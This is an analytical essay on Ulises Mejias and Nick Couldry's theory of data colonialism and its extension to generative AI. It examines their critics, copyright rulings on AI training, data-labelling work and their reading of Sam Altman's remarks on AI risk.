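# Ulises A. Mejias on generative AI as data extraction and colonial appropriation

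## The idea of data colonialism, 2018 to 2023

Ulises A. Mejias (also written Mejías) is a Mexican American media scholar and professor of communication studies at the State University of New York at Oswego. He is best known for the concept of data colonialism, which he developed with Nick Couldry, a sociologist at the London School of Economics. They argue that technology companies take data from human life much as European empires took land. Since 2023 they have extended the argument to generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or code after learning patterns from very large collections of human work.

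Mejias was born in Mexico City, according to the University of Melbourne's *Ulises Ali Mejías*, and wrote a critical book on digital networks, *Off the Network* (2013), before he began collaborating with Couldry. Most of his work on data colonialism is joint work. Mejias and Couldry say in *Data Grab* (2024) that they contribute equally and rotate the order of their names. In June 2020 they and the scholar Paola Ricaurte founded Tierra Común, an international network of thinkers and activists opposed to data colonialism. Mejias had already given a reason for such a network in a piece he wrote alone, *Some thoughts on decolonizing data* (2019), which says that even privileged internet users can learn from peoples who have resisted colonialism for centuries.

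### From the first article to *Data Grab*

Couldry and Mejias started on the idea in January 2016 and first presented it in July 2017, at a conference in Cartagena, Colombia. Jim Thatcher, David O'Sullivan and Dillon Mahmoudi had proposed the term "data colonialism" in 2016, explicitly as a metaphor. In *Data colonialism* (2018), Couldry and Mejias made the stronger claim that everyday dealings with digital platforms normalise the exploitation of people and prepare the way for a new stage of capitalism.

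*The Costs of Connection* (2019), the book-length version by Couldry and Mejias, followed a year later. It defines data as information that flows from human life into someone else's infrastructure, where it can yield a profit. A shopping list counts as data if it is kept in Google's Keep app, but not if it is written on a scrap of paper. The book defines data colonialism as an emerging order that appropriates human life so that companies can continuously extract data from it. Couldry and Mejias argue that this harms people by exposing them to constant monitoring and by turning their lives into a direct input to production.

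Mejias and Couldry wrote *Data Grab* between June 2022 and mid-June 2023, and OpenAI released ChatGPT during that period. The book barely changes their definition of data colonialism, which is now a social order in which the continuous taking of data produces great wealth and great inequality worldwide. The examples are different, though, and they write that surveillance for marketing and profiling was the main worry until recently, and that AI has added another because it now uses people's collective cultural output as raw material.

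### How a generative model learns

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, starts as an enormous set of random numbers called parameters. Training software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be only a fragment of a word). If the text is "the ship sailed into the harbour" and the model, given everything but the last word, assigns "harbour" a probability of 2 per cent, the software adjusts the parameters slightly to raise that probability. The usual measure of error is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the word that came next, so the error is largest when the model gave that word a very low probability. After a vast number of these adjustments, the parameters hold a statistical record of how people write. Many image generators are trained by a related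 method, in which the software adds noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it.

Any single page changes the model's parameters very little, and the value comes from the aggregate. The finished model can sometimes reproduce passages, especially ones that occurred often in its training data, but it does not keep a retrievable copy of every text. Similarly, in *The Costs of Connection*, Couldry and Mejias call data about one person's momentary action worthless until someone combines it with other data. This is also why a system needs more than Jane Austen's novels to imitate her. Mejias and Couldry say it must also learn from other novelists and from what ordinary people have written.

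Still, the concept of data colonialism does not fit generative AI exactly. Training on novels and forum posts turns human expression into an input to production, which is the second of the two harms described in 2019. It need not involve the first, monitoring, because the training text can come from dead writers such as Jane Austen.

### The argument from function

Couldry and Mejias argue that fitness trackers and language models serve the same function as the Spanish conquest. Over five centuries, colonisers used many methods, including conquest, missions, chartered companies and scientific surveys. In *Making data colonialism liveable*, Couldry and Mejias (2019) hold that all these methods dispossessed people of resources and made the dispossession seem normal, which gave capitalism new fuel for growth. They conclude that mass data collection is a new phase of colonialism because it does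 the same with a new resource.

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, draw on historians such as Sven Beckert, who places slavery and forced labour at the core of capitalism's history. They do not simply blame capitalism, because if colonial plunder made industrial capitalism possible, a comparable seizure of data might be preparing the way for whatever follows it. This is where they mainly disagree with Shoshana Zuboff, whose *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) treats the data business as a recent, deviant form of capitalism that reform could rein in.

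In *Data Grab* the pair organise the comparison around "four X's", a formula they borrow from strategy video games: explore, expand, exploit, exterminate.

- **Explore.** Colonial powers sent missions to "discover" places they could control. Technology companies seek out unrecorded areas of life, such as commutes, workouts and health records.
- **Expand.** Empires founded colonies where they could take labour and resources. Platforms spread into homes, towns and workplaces across the world.
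- **Exploit.** A global trading system turned colonial resources into European wealth. Business models turn data into targeted advertising, and into predictions that affect whole groups of people.
- **Exterminate.** Colonisers killed people on an immense scale and also destroyed economic alternatives, as when cheap British textiles ruined Indian spinners and weavers. The modern counterpart is monopoly power that may wipe out other livelihoods and cultures.

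The fourth parallel is by far the weakest because it compares a historical record with a forecast. Mejias and Couldry themselves call economic and cultural extermination a potential consequence that will take time to unfold.

The introduction to *Data Grab* also lists six similarities between historical colonialism and data colonialism:

| Similarity | Historical example | Present-day example |
| --- | --- | --- |
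| Elites treat a resource as "just there" for the taking | Land, natural resources and labour in the Americas, Africa and Asia | Lasso, a US marketing firm, builds target audiences from data on diagnoses and medications |
| The taking supports a new social and economic order that locks it in | A colonial order built over centuries | People reorganise daily life around the rules Google sets |
| States and corporations work together | The British South Africa Company, operating under state licence | Alliances between technology firms and governments in China, India, the US and Europe |
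| The environment suffers | Large-scale mining of precious materials | Energy and water use by data centres |
| Deep inequality separates elites from exploited labour | Colonisers counted the people already on the land as worth nothing | New forms of racial and gender discrimination |
| A "civilising" story disguises the taking | Promises of progress or Christian salvation | The story around Facebook's internet infrastructure for more than thirty African countries |

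Individually, several of these similarities are not specific to colonialism. A steel industry in a rich country can also damage the environment, depend on the state and enrich its owners at the workers' expense. The argument depends mostly on the first similarity, which is treating other people's resources as free to take.

The book's most vivid example concerns consent. In 1513 Spanish officials drew up the *Requerimiento*, a demand for submission that conquistadors read out in Spanish to people who did not speak it. Mejias and Couldry compare it to the original terms of service for Google's Chrome browser, which gave Google a perpetual, irrevocable licence to content that users submitted. They add that Google will not enslave anyone, and that the similarity is the use of incomprehensible language to make a first act of taking look legitimate. The example is weaker than the book suggests.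 Mejias and Couldry date the terms to 2007 and suggest that Google later softened its wording because it no longer needed blunt language, but Google released Chrome in September 2008 and dropped the clause within days because users had read it and objected.

### What the authors concede

Mejias and Couldry acknowledge that data is a different kind of asset from land. Any number of parties can exploit the same data set without using it up, which makes data what economists call a non-rival good. In what is now Zimbabwe, by contrast, colonial wars had put about half the land in the hands of European migrants by 1930, when they made up 5 per cent of the population. The Ndebele could no longer use land that settlers had fenced. A novelist whose book ends up in a training set still has the book, though she may lose income or control. Mejias and Couldry reply that extraction is only the first step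 in building an unequal order. That is fair, but they then have to show harm in what follows the copying, because copying alone does not deprive anyone in the way a landgrab does.

The 2021 article lists three further differences. Physical violence plays a smaller part in establishing data colonialism. Its power has two centres, China and the West. Its forms of oppression are new, work on a different timescale, and may disrupt people's ways of life less. *The Costs of Connection* also rejects any talk of a "new slavery", citing Frederick Douglass, who objected in the mid-nineteenth century to calling every bad thing slavery.

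Some critics think the concession about violence refutes the theory. María Soledad Segura and Silvio Waisbord argued in 2019 that the methods of datafication are not colonial, because brutal force does not characterise them, and that "data extractivism" is the correct description. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial methods always varied, and that legal and scientific forms of control replaced physical violence as colonial relations developed. But in most colonies those methods came after a conquest or under the threat of one, whereas data companies began collecting data from the web without military force. Couldry and Mejias also say that data companies inherit a world shaped by earlier conquest, but this supports only the weaker claim that today's data practices are a consequence of colonialism, rather than a new instance of it.

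### Whether "colonialism" is a metaphor here

In 2019 Mejias and Couldry wrote that they used the word colonialism "not as a metaphor", and held that data practices are literally a new phase of it. They are more cautious in *Data Grab*, where they call colonial history a "lens" and write that "to compare is not necessarily to equate". The two positions can be reconciled, because plantation colonialism and settler colonialism differed a great deal but were both colonialism, and Mejias and Couldry want data colonialism to count as another variety. But that claim needs a definition of colonialism that excludes other things, while a lens only has to be useful.

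Defining colonialism by its function makes it hard to distinguish from other kinds of dispossession. Between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, English landowners enclosed common land, Parliament legalised much of it, and many villagers who lost their access became wage labourers in a growing capitalist economy. Enclosure fits the definition because it normalised dispossession and fed capitalism, but few historians would call it colonialism. Couldry and Mejias discuss this kind of case only briefly, granting that landgrabs matter to capitalism too but saying that the most obvious historical reference point is still colonial. The sociologist Antonio Casilli had warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", in which writers treat any international power relation as neocolonial. A definition by function alone is even broader, since it does not require two countries.

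The same 2021 article offers a narrower test. Couldry and Mejias write that the constant in colonialism is a vision of the world's resources that a particular few use to justify universal claims to them. An English landlord claimed only the local common, whereas a company that trains a model on whatever it can collect from the public internet claims something closer to everything. Couldry and Mejias quote a fitting slogan from Google, which announced in 2019, a day after a privacy fine, that data is "more like sunlight than oil". This test suits generative AI better than the purely functional one, but it leaves out rule by an outside power over a subject people, which is what most readers understand by colonialism. It also counts an Irish novelist with a water-drinking app among the colonised, an example Couldry and Mejias use in 2019.

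Stefano Calzati's *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”* (2020) faults the theory for an "essentialist" idea of colonialism that overlooks the concrete historical and material roots of the process, especially in China. Couldry and Mejias find it "curious" that anyone should regard general theory as itself a colonising move. They argue that the promoters of Big Data make universal claims, so their opponents need a general account too. This answers the complaint about generality but doesn't resolve the problem of China. European powers and Japan forced concessions from China in the nineteenth century, yet the theory now treats it as one of two colonising centres. A shared function between old and new colonialism could explain this change much better than a continuous history running from the European landgrab to the present.

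In *More than Extraction* (2023) and a shorter essay, *Between Knowledge and Value*, Catriona Gray accepts that colonial power shapes the data economy but doubts that "extraction" adequately describes how. She points out that colonies also served as testing grounds for techniques of government, and that companies and states take data on unequal terms, with policing and border control exposing racialised people to far more surveillance and experiment. She prefers "dispossession", in a sense she takes from the theorist Robert Nichols, for a process that turns something into property in the act of taking it. The idea applies well to training data, since a forum post that nobody regarded as an asset becomes one when a company gathers it with billions of others. Given such specific objections, Garcia-Arranz's favourable review (2025) seems too generous in calling the central thesis of *Data Grab*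 "unassailable".

The legal scholar Chinmayi Arun admires the book but objects to its central image. In *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, Arun (2025) argues that talk of grabbing and extracting suggests data exists in a raw form before anyone takes it, when in fact people construct datasets and, in doing so, sort other people by gender, race or other categories. She compares the violence of recording data less to stealing a community's oil than to rebuilding a seafaring town without piers. She adds that Mejias and Couldry understand this better than the image implies, and in 2019 they did write that human data is "not actually raw" and called data a social construct, unlike oil. She objects that they blame AI and its algorithms for harmful classification when much of it happens earlier, in the datasets.

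Permission and payment would go some way towards repairing the wrong if it lies in the taking, but if it lies in the classifying, a company could license every item in a training set and still do the damage. Generative AI involves both. The idea of taking fits a novel or a song better than a record of someone's clicks, because the novel or song is complete before any developer copies it. But developers also decide which languages to include, what to filter out and which captions to attach to pictures of people, and paying the novelist a royalty would not change those decisions.

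## Training data as appropriation, 2023 to 2024

In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry call collective culture the raw material of generative AI and suggest that some of it may come from videos on social media or voice messages on people's phones. The use of voice messages is speculation, but videos are very likely a source. GZERO Media's *How AI models are grabbing the world's data* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI scraped YouTube, and that Google kept quiet because it was doing the same.

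Few people dispute that models depend on other people's work. OpenAI told legislators that training today's leading models without copyrighted material would be "impossible". People disagree about whether using this work is morally wrong. Mejias and Couldry hold that taking from a culture wrongs the people who made it together, even if no individual could prove a loss.

### Notice without consent

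In July 2023 Google revised its privacy policy to say that it may train AI models on publicly available information. Mejias and Couldry object that Google did this without asking anyone's permission. The change was limited, since the earlier wording already covered "language models" and Google Translate, but the new policy also named Google's chatbot Bard among the products that would benefit.

They discuss Google's policy alongside Chrome's early terms of service and the *Requerimiento* of 1513, the Spanish demand for submission. The policy resembles the *Requerimiento* more closely than Chrome's terms do, because Chrome users had at least installed the browser, while the policy also covers people who have never used a Google product but whose words appear on a public page.

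Mejias and Couldry argue that extraction depends on people not fully understanding the terms, but their own evidence suggests otherwise. A Cenú chief insisted that the Spaniards explain the *Requerimiento*, then said that a Pope who gave away land that was not his must be a drunk. He understood the document but had no power to refuse it. Similarly, journalists explained Google's policy in plain English within days, and Google kept it. In September 2023 Google let website owners opt out of training for Bard, but this didn't help people who had posted on someone else's site.

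### The music behind MusicLM

The book's most concrete case is MusicLM, a Google model that turns written descriptions into music. Agostinelli, Denk and colleagues (2023) confirm Mejias and Couldry's figure in *MusicLM*, reporting that they trained the model's main components on five million audio clips, or 280,000 hours of music. Listening to it all without a break would take about 32 years.

The system converts sound into a sequence of coded units, and the model learns to predict the next unit, much as a language model predicts the next word. A separate model, which Google had already trained to match music with text, connects the sound to written descriptions. Because nobody had to write captions, the training set could include five million clips.

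Mejias and Couldry think it "not likely" that Google paid to license all this music, which is a reasonable guess. Agostinelli and colleagues name the Free Music Archive, a library of openly licensed recordings, as the source for two supporting components, but they describe the main dataset without giving a source or licence.

Google's researchers tested how much their music model copies. They prompted it with up to ten seconds of music from the training set, had it generate the next five seconds, and compared its coded units with those of the original. Fewer than 0.2 per cent of the examples matched exactly, and about 1 per cent matched approximately. Even so, the researchers warned of "potential misappropriation of creative content" and said they had no plans to release the model. Google later released a version that refuses requests to imitate specific artists. Mejias and Couldry suspect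 that fear of lawsuits explains the delay, but their main complaint does not depend on copying, because even a model that never reproduced any of its training music would owe its abilities to those 280,000 hours of recordings.

Licensing would not fully answer this complaint either. Suppose Google had paid $10 for each of the 4.2 million tracks. The bill would be $42 million, and a musician with fifty tracks in the set would earn $500 if she owned the rights. The fee for a recording by the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti would go to its owner. Kuti's Afrobeat drew on West African highlife, Yoruba percussion, jazz and funk, and most of the people who developed those styles would get nothing. A $1,000 fee would raise the bill to $4.2 billion, but the money would still go to the same owners, and nobody would gain a say in how Google uses the model.

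The obvious objection is that Kuti didn't pay the inventors of highlife either. Musicians have always learned from one another for free, and a rule against it would do more harm to music than MusicLM has. The complaint must therefore rest on something other than learning from a shared culture, and Mejias and Couldry point to purpose, because a corporation is using the music to train a machine that will do musicians' work faster and more cheaply. If that is the wrong, a collective payment would fit it better than individual licences. France already charges a similar levy on devices and media used for private copying and reserves a quarter of the proceeds for cultural projects.

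### The Doctrine of Discovery

In their 2024 Truthout essay *AI Companies Want to Colonize Our Data. Here's How We Stop Them*, Mejias and Couldry write that the word colonialism "is not being used metaphorically here", a somewhat less cautious position than in *Data Grab*. They also identify a legal precedent for this kind of taking. British colonisers claimed that Australia was *terra nullius*, no one's land, although people had lived there for millennia. Mejias and Couldry call this the Doctrine of Discovery, "a colonial version of 'finders, keepers'". They argue that companies repeat the claim when they treat digital content and biometric data as mere "exhaust", and they trace a progression from cheap land to cheap labour to "cheap data". The data is cheap because companies declare that it has no owner and so pay nothing for it, although it is valuable.

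Jordan Loewen-Colón, a Taino and Mennonite scholar of AI ethics, makes a parallel argument in *How Colonial Law Shaped Modern Data Extraction*, an episode of the podcast Mapping the Doctrine of Discovery. He starts from terms of service that users must accept and cannot negotiate, and coins the phrase "Data Nullius" for treating attention and behaviour as ownerless resources.

The essay conflates two distinct legal ideas. Under *terra nullius*, the inhabitants own nothing. The Doctrine of Discovery, as the US Supreme Court set it out in *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), let Native nations keep occupying their land but barred them from selling it to anyone except the government. That took away their bargaining power even before settlers took the land. The American doctrine fits data much better, because someone who posts a photograph keeps it but has little say over who else profits from it.

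Mejias and Couldry warn that it is "almost impossible" to reclaim a resource after someone has appropriated it. Australia is a partial counterexample. Its High Court rejected *terra nullius* and recognised native title in the *Mabo* case of 1992, but only after more than two hundred years of British settlement.

Mejias and Couldry wrongly write that OpenAI "began a fundraising round for $7 trillion" in early 2024, a claim they use to illustrate the huge profits that investors expected. The original Wall Street Journal report, as Fortune (2024) summarised it, was about a project in which OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power suppliers would build chip factories together, at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. Within about a week, Stephanie Palazzolo (2024), in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive had privately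 described the figure as the total that all participants would need to invest over a period of years, including in land and power. The essay's argument does not depend on the figure.

### Copyright and its limits

Novelists, artists and newspapers were already suing AI companies when the Truthout essay appeared. Mejias and Couldry ask what happens to everything else, such as emails, family photos and home videos, which people treat as "a sort of commons that nobody owns". They say that no high-profile court case concerns this material, and that the copyright suits do not address the larger injustice.

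This description of the law is misleading. A holiday photo or a long post usually has copyright as soon as it is created, but there are practical obstacles to enforcing it. An American must register a work before suing over it, and can generally claim the more generous statutory damages only if she registered before the infringement began. Publishers routinely register novels, but hardly anyone registers holiday photos. People also grant platforms broad licences when they sign up. And copyright does not cover facts about a person, so it doesn't help someone who objects to a company learning her habits or face.

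Some well-publicised lawsuits had also concerned ordinary people's data. In June 2023 a California law firm filed a class action accusing OpenAI of taking personal information from millions of internet users. It sued Google in July, within two weeks of the change to the company's privacy policy. The plaintiffs dropped the OpenAI case that September. Plaintiffs in neither suit won anything close to what book authors later obtained, so the essay's broader point about who benefits from the law holds up.

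Two federal judges in California ruled on AI training in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge accepted training on books as fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but he did not excuse Anthropic's library of pirated books. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market, but he added that such training would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* stresses that both decisions depended on their facts.

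Anthropic then settled *Bartz* for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, reports that the settlement won approval in July 2026. The judge had already accepted the training and Anthropic was paying for the pirated copies, so the settlement isn't quite the benchmark for training on unlicensed material that Mills takes it to be. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office. A writer whose unregistered book was in the same pirated library got nothing, which is strong evidence for the essay's claim about whom copyright protects.

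The first appellate ruling came on 29 September 2026. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, had trained a legal search tool on material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries that Thomson Reuters's editors write for court decisions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The use was not fair because Ross wanted to compete directly with Thomson Reuters and used its material for a very similar purpose.

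Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging, which goes well beyond the holding as Montgomery-Reeves states it. According to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, but copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in pending AI suits almost immediately. Writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights-holders, Madigan (2026) argues in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling threatens those defendants. Some authors oppose the ruling, and Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court for protecting the headnotes and for doing "a disservice to fair use". Williams (2026), in *Where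 US Courts Stand on AI Training*, notes that the wider question was still open in early November 2026.

These outcomes show that people with registered works can fight back, so the essay's description of the data grab as "largely uncontested" now seems dated. They are less relevant to the claim about shared culture, because all the successful plaintiffs were owners and a ruling for owners gives nothing to anyone else. The Ross case is particularly hard to fit into a theory of appropriation. Court decisions belong to nobody under American law, but Thomson Reuters built a profitable private product by summarising them, then sued a smaller company for learning from the summaries. Someone who shares Mejias and Couldry's view of the commons would struggle to support either side.

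### What copying takes away

Mejias and Couldry concede that data is non-rival, so copying it leaves the original in place. What, then, do people lose?

A novelist who cannot keep her book out of a training set loses some control over it, and she cannot easily get that control back because developers have no reliable way to delete one book's influence from a finished model. But writers give up some control whenever they publish, since a rival may study their work and learn from it without asking. Loss of control alone cannot amount to theft, or every influence would count as theft.

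Lost income is more promising, though there are two kinds. A missing licence fee is a loss only if the writer had a right to one, which the two sides dispute. Lost sales are a real harm under any theory of ownership. Many people can use the same photograph at once, but a client can spend the same money only once, so an illustrator whose clients switch to generated images is poorer. This harm falls on people who sell creative work and hardly affects someone whose old forum posts helped to train the same model.

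For those people, the best answer is bargaining power. In early 2024 Reddit agreed to license its users' posts to Google, reportedly for about $60 million a year. Split equally among Reddit's roughly 73 million daily users, that would have been 82 cents each a year. No single user could have negotiated even that, since a model works just as well without any one person's posts. Together the posts were worth the full amount, but the money went to Reddit, which had written almost none of them. Users could still collectively refuse to supply new posts, but that would not affect the models companies have already trained on the old ones.

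"Appropriation" is defensible here, but the loss is much smaller than "landgrab" suggests. Reddit's users lost a share of a gain that most of them did not know existed, while the Ndebele lost the land they lived on.

### Dodds on the data commons

The University of Melbourne lists Mejias as sole author of "AI and the tyranny of the data commons", an Al Jazeera op-ed dated 19 August 2023. Leigh Dodds, a British open-data specialist, replied that September in *Please skip Hardin, just focus on Ostrom*. Dodds (2023) accepts what he takes to be the op-ed's core observation, that platforms have "hoovered up" data for their own benefit, but rejects most of the rest.

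Dodds says Mejias based part of his case on data being a non-rival good. Dodds calls that argument "fairly garbled" and thinks Mejias should have concentrated on excludability, the ability to keep others from using something. This is good advice, because AI developers collect text that anyone can read, and many of them then sell access to a model whose parameters and training data they keep secret. The original text is as available as before, but the public has no claim on what the company made from it. Excludability also helps distinguish companies that release their models from those that don't, which non-rivalry cannot do. Meta, for example, gave back part of what it had made when it released the parameters of its Llama 2 model for download in July 2023. If the wrong lies in exclusion, Meta did less wrong than a company that keeps its model closed. The release makes no difference if the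 wrong lies in taking the text without consent.

Dodds also objects that Mejias, as he reads him, built the op-ed around Garrett Hardin's "The Tragedy of the Commons" (1968). Hardin argued that herders sharing a pasture will ruin it, because each one keeps the whole profit from an extra animal while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems and found that many communities manage them well for generations, with rules about who may use the resource and penalties for breaking them. Dodds calls Hardin's theory "debunked" and complains that the op-ed mentions Ostrom only briefly and dismissively. "Debunked" is a little strong, since Hardin's reasoning still applies to a resource with no rules, and he later said he should have called it the *unmanaged* commons. But the theory fits data poorly in any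 case, because reading a text does not use it up.

Dodds's best point is that there are many data commons, not just one, and that some are successful, but the open web isn't one of them. He faults Mejias for declaring everything broken without looking at the commons that work. The Truthout essay has the same weakness. It treats everyone's emails, photos and videos as a single commons, though no community governs them and their owners never agreed to share them all. Dodds does not name a successful commons, but Wikipedia is an obvious candidate, since its volunteer editors write and enforce detailed rules.

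Wikipedia also shows the limits of his reply. Its rules govern its editors, and its licence lets outsiders reuse the text, even commercially, if they give credit and share adaptations on the same terms. AI companies have trained models heavily on it. In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the bandwidth it used for downloads of images and video had grown by 50 per cent since January 2024, largely because of automated programs collecting material for AI. The images may be non-rival, but downloading them uses limited server capacity, which the foundation pays for mostly out of donations.

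## Labour, corporate power and AI risk in his work of 2024

A model that has only learned to predict text from the web will readily reproduce the web's abuse and violence, so developers also need people to help prevent this. Some write sample answers or choose the better of two, and training software adjusts the model towards the answers they prefer. Others label disturbing passages so that a filter can learn to recognise similar ones. This data work is one of two different things Mejias and Couldry mean by exploitation.

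### Paid work and leisure

In an April 2024 interview with Anna D'Alton of the LSE Review of Books, Mejias and Couldry point out that comfortable users may benefit from the system. These users hire gig workers rather than doing gig work, and they don't see YouTube's most violent videos because badly paid moderators in the Philippines do the "traumatising work" of finding and flagging them.

They also claim that data colonialism exploits everybody. Marxists usually locate exploitation in the workplace, they say, but this kind "happens everywhere and all the time", even when people are relaxing with friends and family, because companies collect data then too.

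"Exploitation" does not mean the same thing in both claims. For Marx, an employer exploits workers by keeping part of the value they produce, and workers accept this because they need to earn a living. The data work behind ChatGPT fits this definition well. OpenAI hired a contractor that paid Kenyan workers as little as $1.32 an hour to sift through examples of violence, hate speech and sexual abuse, as Truthdig's *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?* recounts, and the work left some of them traumatised. Time magazine investigated the contract and reported in January 2023 that OpenAI paid the contractor $12.50 an hour. That is over $10 an hour more than the lowest-paid workers received, although the contractor also had other costs to cover.

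By contrast, a woman who posts holiday photos on Instagram for her sister loses no working time and would probably have shared them anyway. Her contribution is also tiny, if Reddit's 82 cents per user per year is any guide. Some media theorists call such activity unpaid labour, an idea that goes back to Dallas Smythe's argument in the 1970s that television audiences work for advertisers. Mejias and Couldry say instead that people contribute while doing "the opposite of working". They therefore don't have to treat friendship as work, but they also can't use Marx's account of the workplace to explain what is wrong. They need a looser idea of exploitation, in which a company takes unfair advantage of people who have little choice about its terms. That idea is plausible, but the wrong it describes is much milder than the one in Kenya, and the Instagram user mainly needs a way to refuse rather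 than the better pay and counselling that the labeller needs.

The claim that data work follows old colonial inequalities is only partly right. A 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the Communications Workers of America and the campaign group TechEquity found a median wage of $15 an hour. In October 2025 Mercor, a company that recruits lawyers, doctors and other professionals to train models, said its average pay was more than $85 an hour. Colonial history helps to explain why the worst-paid work went to Kenya and the Philippines. It explains less about the Americans earning $15 an hour, who are poor by the standards of a rich country.

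Arun agrees that colonial inequalities shape this work but thinks they don't fully explain it. Outsourced workers depend on unpaid care from relatives, mostly women, so in effect the family subsidises the contractor. Arun also cites the scholar Kalindi Vora, who interviewed call-centre workers and Indian computer engineers and concluded that the international division of labour denies people like them stability, creativity and meaningful work. A pay rise alone would not give them these things.

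Arun adds that the Kenyan workers made ChatGPT less violent, sexist and racist in dominant languages, though the model is unlikely to be proficient in their own languages. This last claim is too pessimistic about Swahili. On a broad multiple-choice exam OpenAI gave GPT-4 in March 2023, the model scored 78.5 per cent in Swahili and 85.5 per cent in English. Arun's point holds better for smaller Kenyan languages such as Luo, which have far less text online.

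### Few buyers and many sellers

Mejias and Couldry told D'Alton that the internet had become a monopsony, in which a handful of platforms "buy" people's data, or rather get it for free. (Economists reserve "monopsony" for a single buyer and call a market with a few buyers an oligopsony.) They also said that communication between many people now has to go through "a many-to-one filter", which concentrates power. If two neighbours organise a protest on Facebook, for example, Meta's ranking software determines whether one sees the other's post.

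In the standard example of monopsony, a mine in an isolated town can pay low wages because the miners have nowhere else to work, and a second mine would push wages up. More buyers would not raise the price of training data in this way. If developers do not need permission to copy a forum post, the writer cannot withhold it and the price is zero, whether there is one developer or ten. Reddit got paid because it could restrict access to its posts. Monopsony fits data work better, since a labeller in Nairobi may have only a few contractors to choose from.

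Mavrlja's *Review of Mejias and Couldry's Data Grab* lists Google, Amazon, Facebook, Apple and Microsoft as the book's American data empires, and Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi as its Chinese ones. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and only Google is on that list. Anthropic and OpenAI caught up without decades of accumulated user data, which suggests that large stores of personal data matter less for generative AI than Mejias and Couldry's theory implies.

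They did need a lot of money and computing power, and much of it came from companies on the list. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and had signed another contract by January 2023, when OpenAI was seeking a further $10 billion, according to Cade Metz's New York Times profile of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, republished in the NZ Herald (2023). Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Power is still concentrated, but computing is scarcer than data.

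Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so a hospital can run one on its own servers without any outside company seeing what its doctors type. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading models. Open-weight models weaken the many-to-one filter, but they don't resolve Mejias's complaint about where the training data came from. In a post about Latam-GPT, an open project to build a Latin American model, Mejias (2025) wrote that such projects do too little to challenge the "extractivist and capitalist premises" of generative AI.

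### "AI is smarter than humans"

In *Data Grab*, Mejias and Couldry identify three modern versions of the colonial "civilising" story: that everyone wants an easier life, that platforms are how people connect, and that AI is smarter than humans.

Electricity in the Madras Presidency, a province of British India, is the book's best example of how a civilising story can be partly true. In the early twentieth century the supply first served white residents and later reached hospitals, trams and cinemas. Indians benefited from the system but did not control it. It also powered weapons factories, electrified prison fences and earned money for British companies.

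The story about AI's intelligence also has some truth to it. GPT-4 scored in the 90th percentile on the American bar exam, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023), and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. The conclusion that companies draw from the story matters more. As Mejias and Couldry describe the argument, more data makes AI smarter, smarter AI can solve people's problems, and so people should surrender their data. They call the premise "deeply flawed" because it relies on extraction and leaves most people worse off. But these are moral objections, and more data did help to make language models better. The argument is weakest where it concludes that people should surrender their data, since a hospital could share scans for cancer research on conditions that its patients had agreed to, and researchers would still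 get their data.

In an August 2026 interview with İLKE Vakfı, a Turkish foundation, Mejias says that promises to cure cancer or solve global warming are often exaggerated, and that they assume technology executives know what is best for everyone. He asks, "to whom does the authority to define progress belong?"

Altman gave an unusually clear example of what worries Mejias. Metz reports in the NZ Herald that Altman wanted OpenAI to capture much of the world's wealth by building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can, and then to redistribute that wealth. Altman mentioned figures of up to $100 trillion. He was not sure how the company would share it out, but he once told Metz, "I feel like the AGI can help with that." He was using the supposed intelligence of a future machine as a reason to leave open who would get what.

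### Altman and the risk of catastrophe

Mejias and Couldry write that, for Altman, the prospect of AI solving humanity's problems justifies "the risk of destroying the world as we know it". Metz's profile of Altman uses almost the same phrase, but to describe something Altman worried about, and Metz does not report him calling the risk worth taking.

Altman's other statements from 2023 are also more guarded than the book suggests. Fortune (2023) reported that in January he called the good case for AI "just so unbelievably good" that describing it made people sound crazy, and the worst case "lights-out for all of us". He also wanted much more safety work, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. In March he told ABC News that people should be happy that OpenAI was "a little bit scared". He did not share the fear of machines plotting world domination and worried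 more about which humans would be in control. Kelly recounts in *Sam Altman warns AI could kill us all* that Altman asked a Senate subcommittee for regulation in May.

Altman's closest remark to the bargain in the book came in June, after Mejias and Couldry had finished writing. He said it would be good to end poverty, "but we're going to have to manage the risk to get there", according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI is ‘most important step yet’* (2023). He was talking about managing the risk, which is different from declaring it worthwhile. The book also shifts from the end of the world to a much less severe outcome in its next sentence, which has Altman accepting massive disruption to "social values and institutions".

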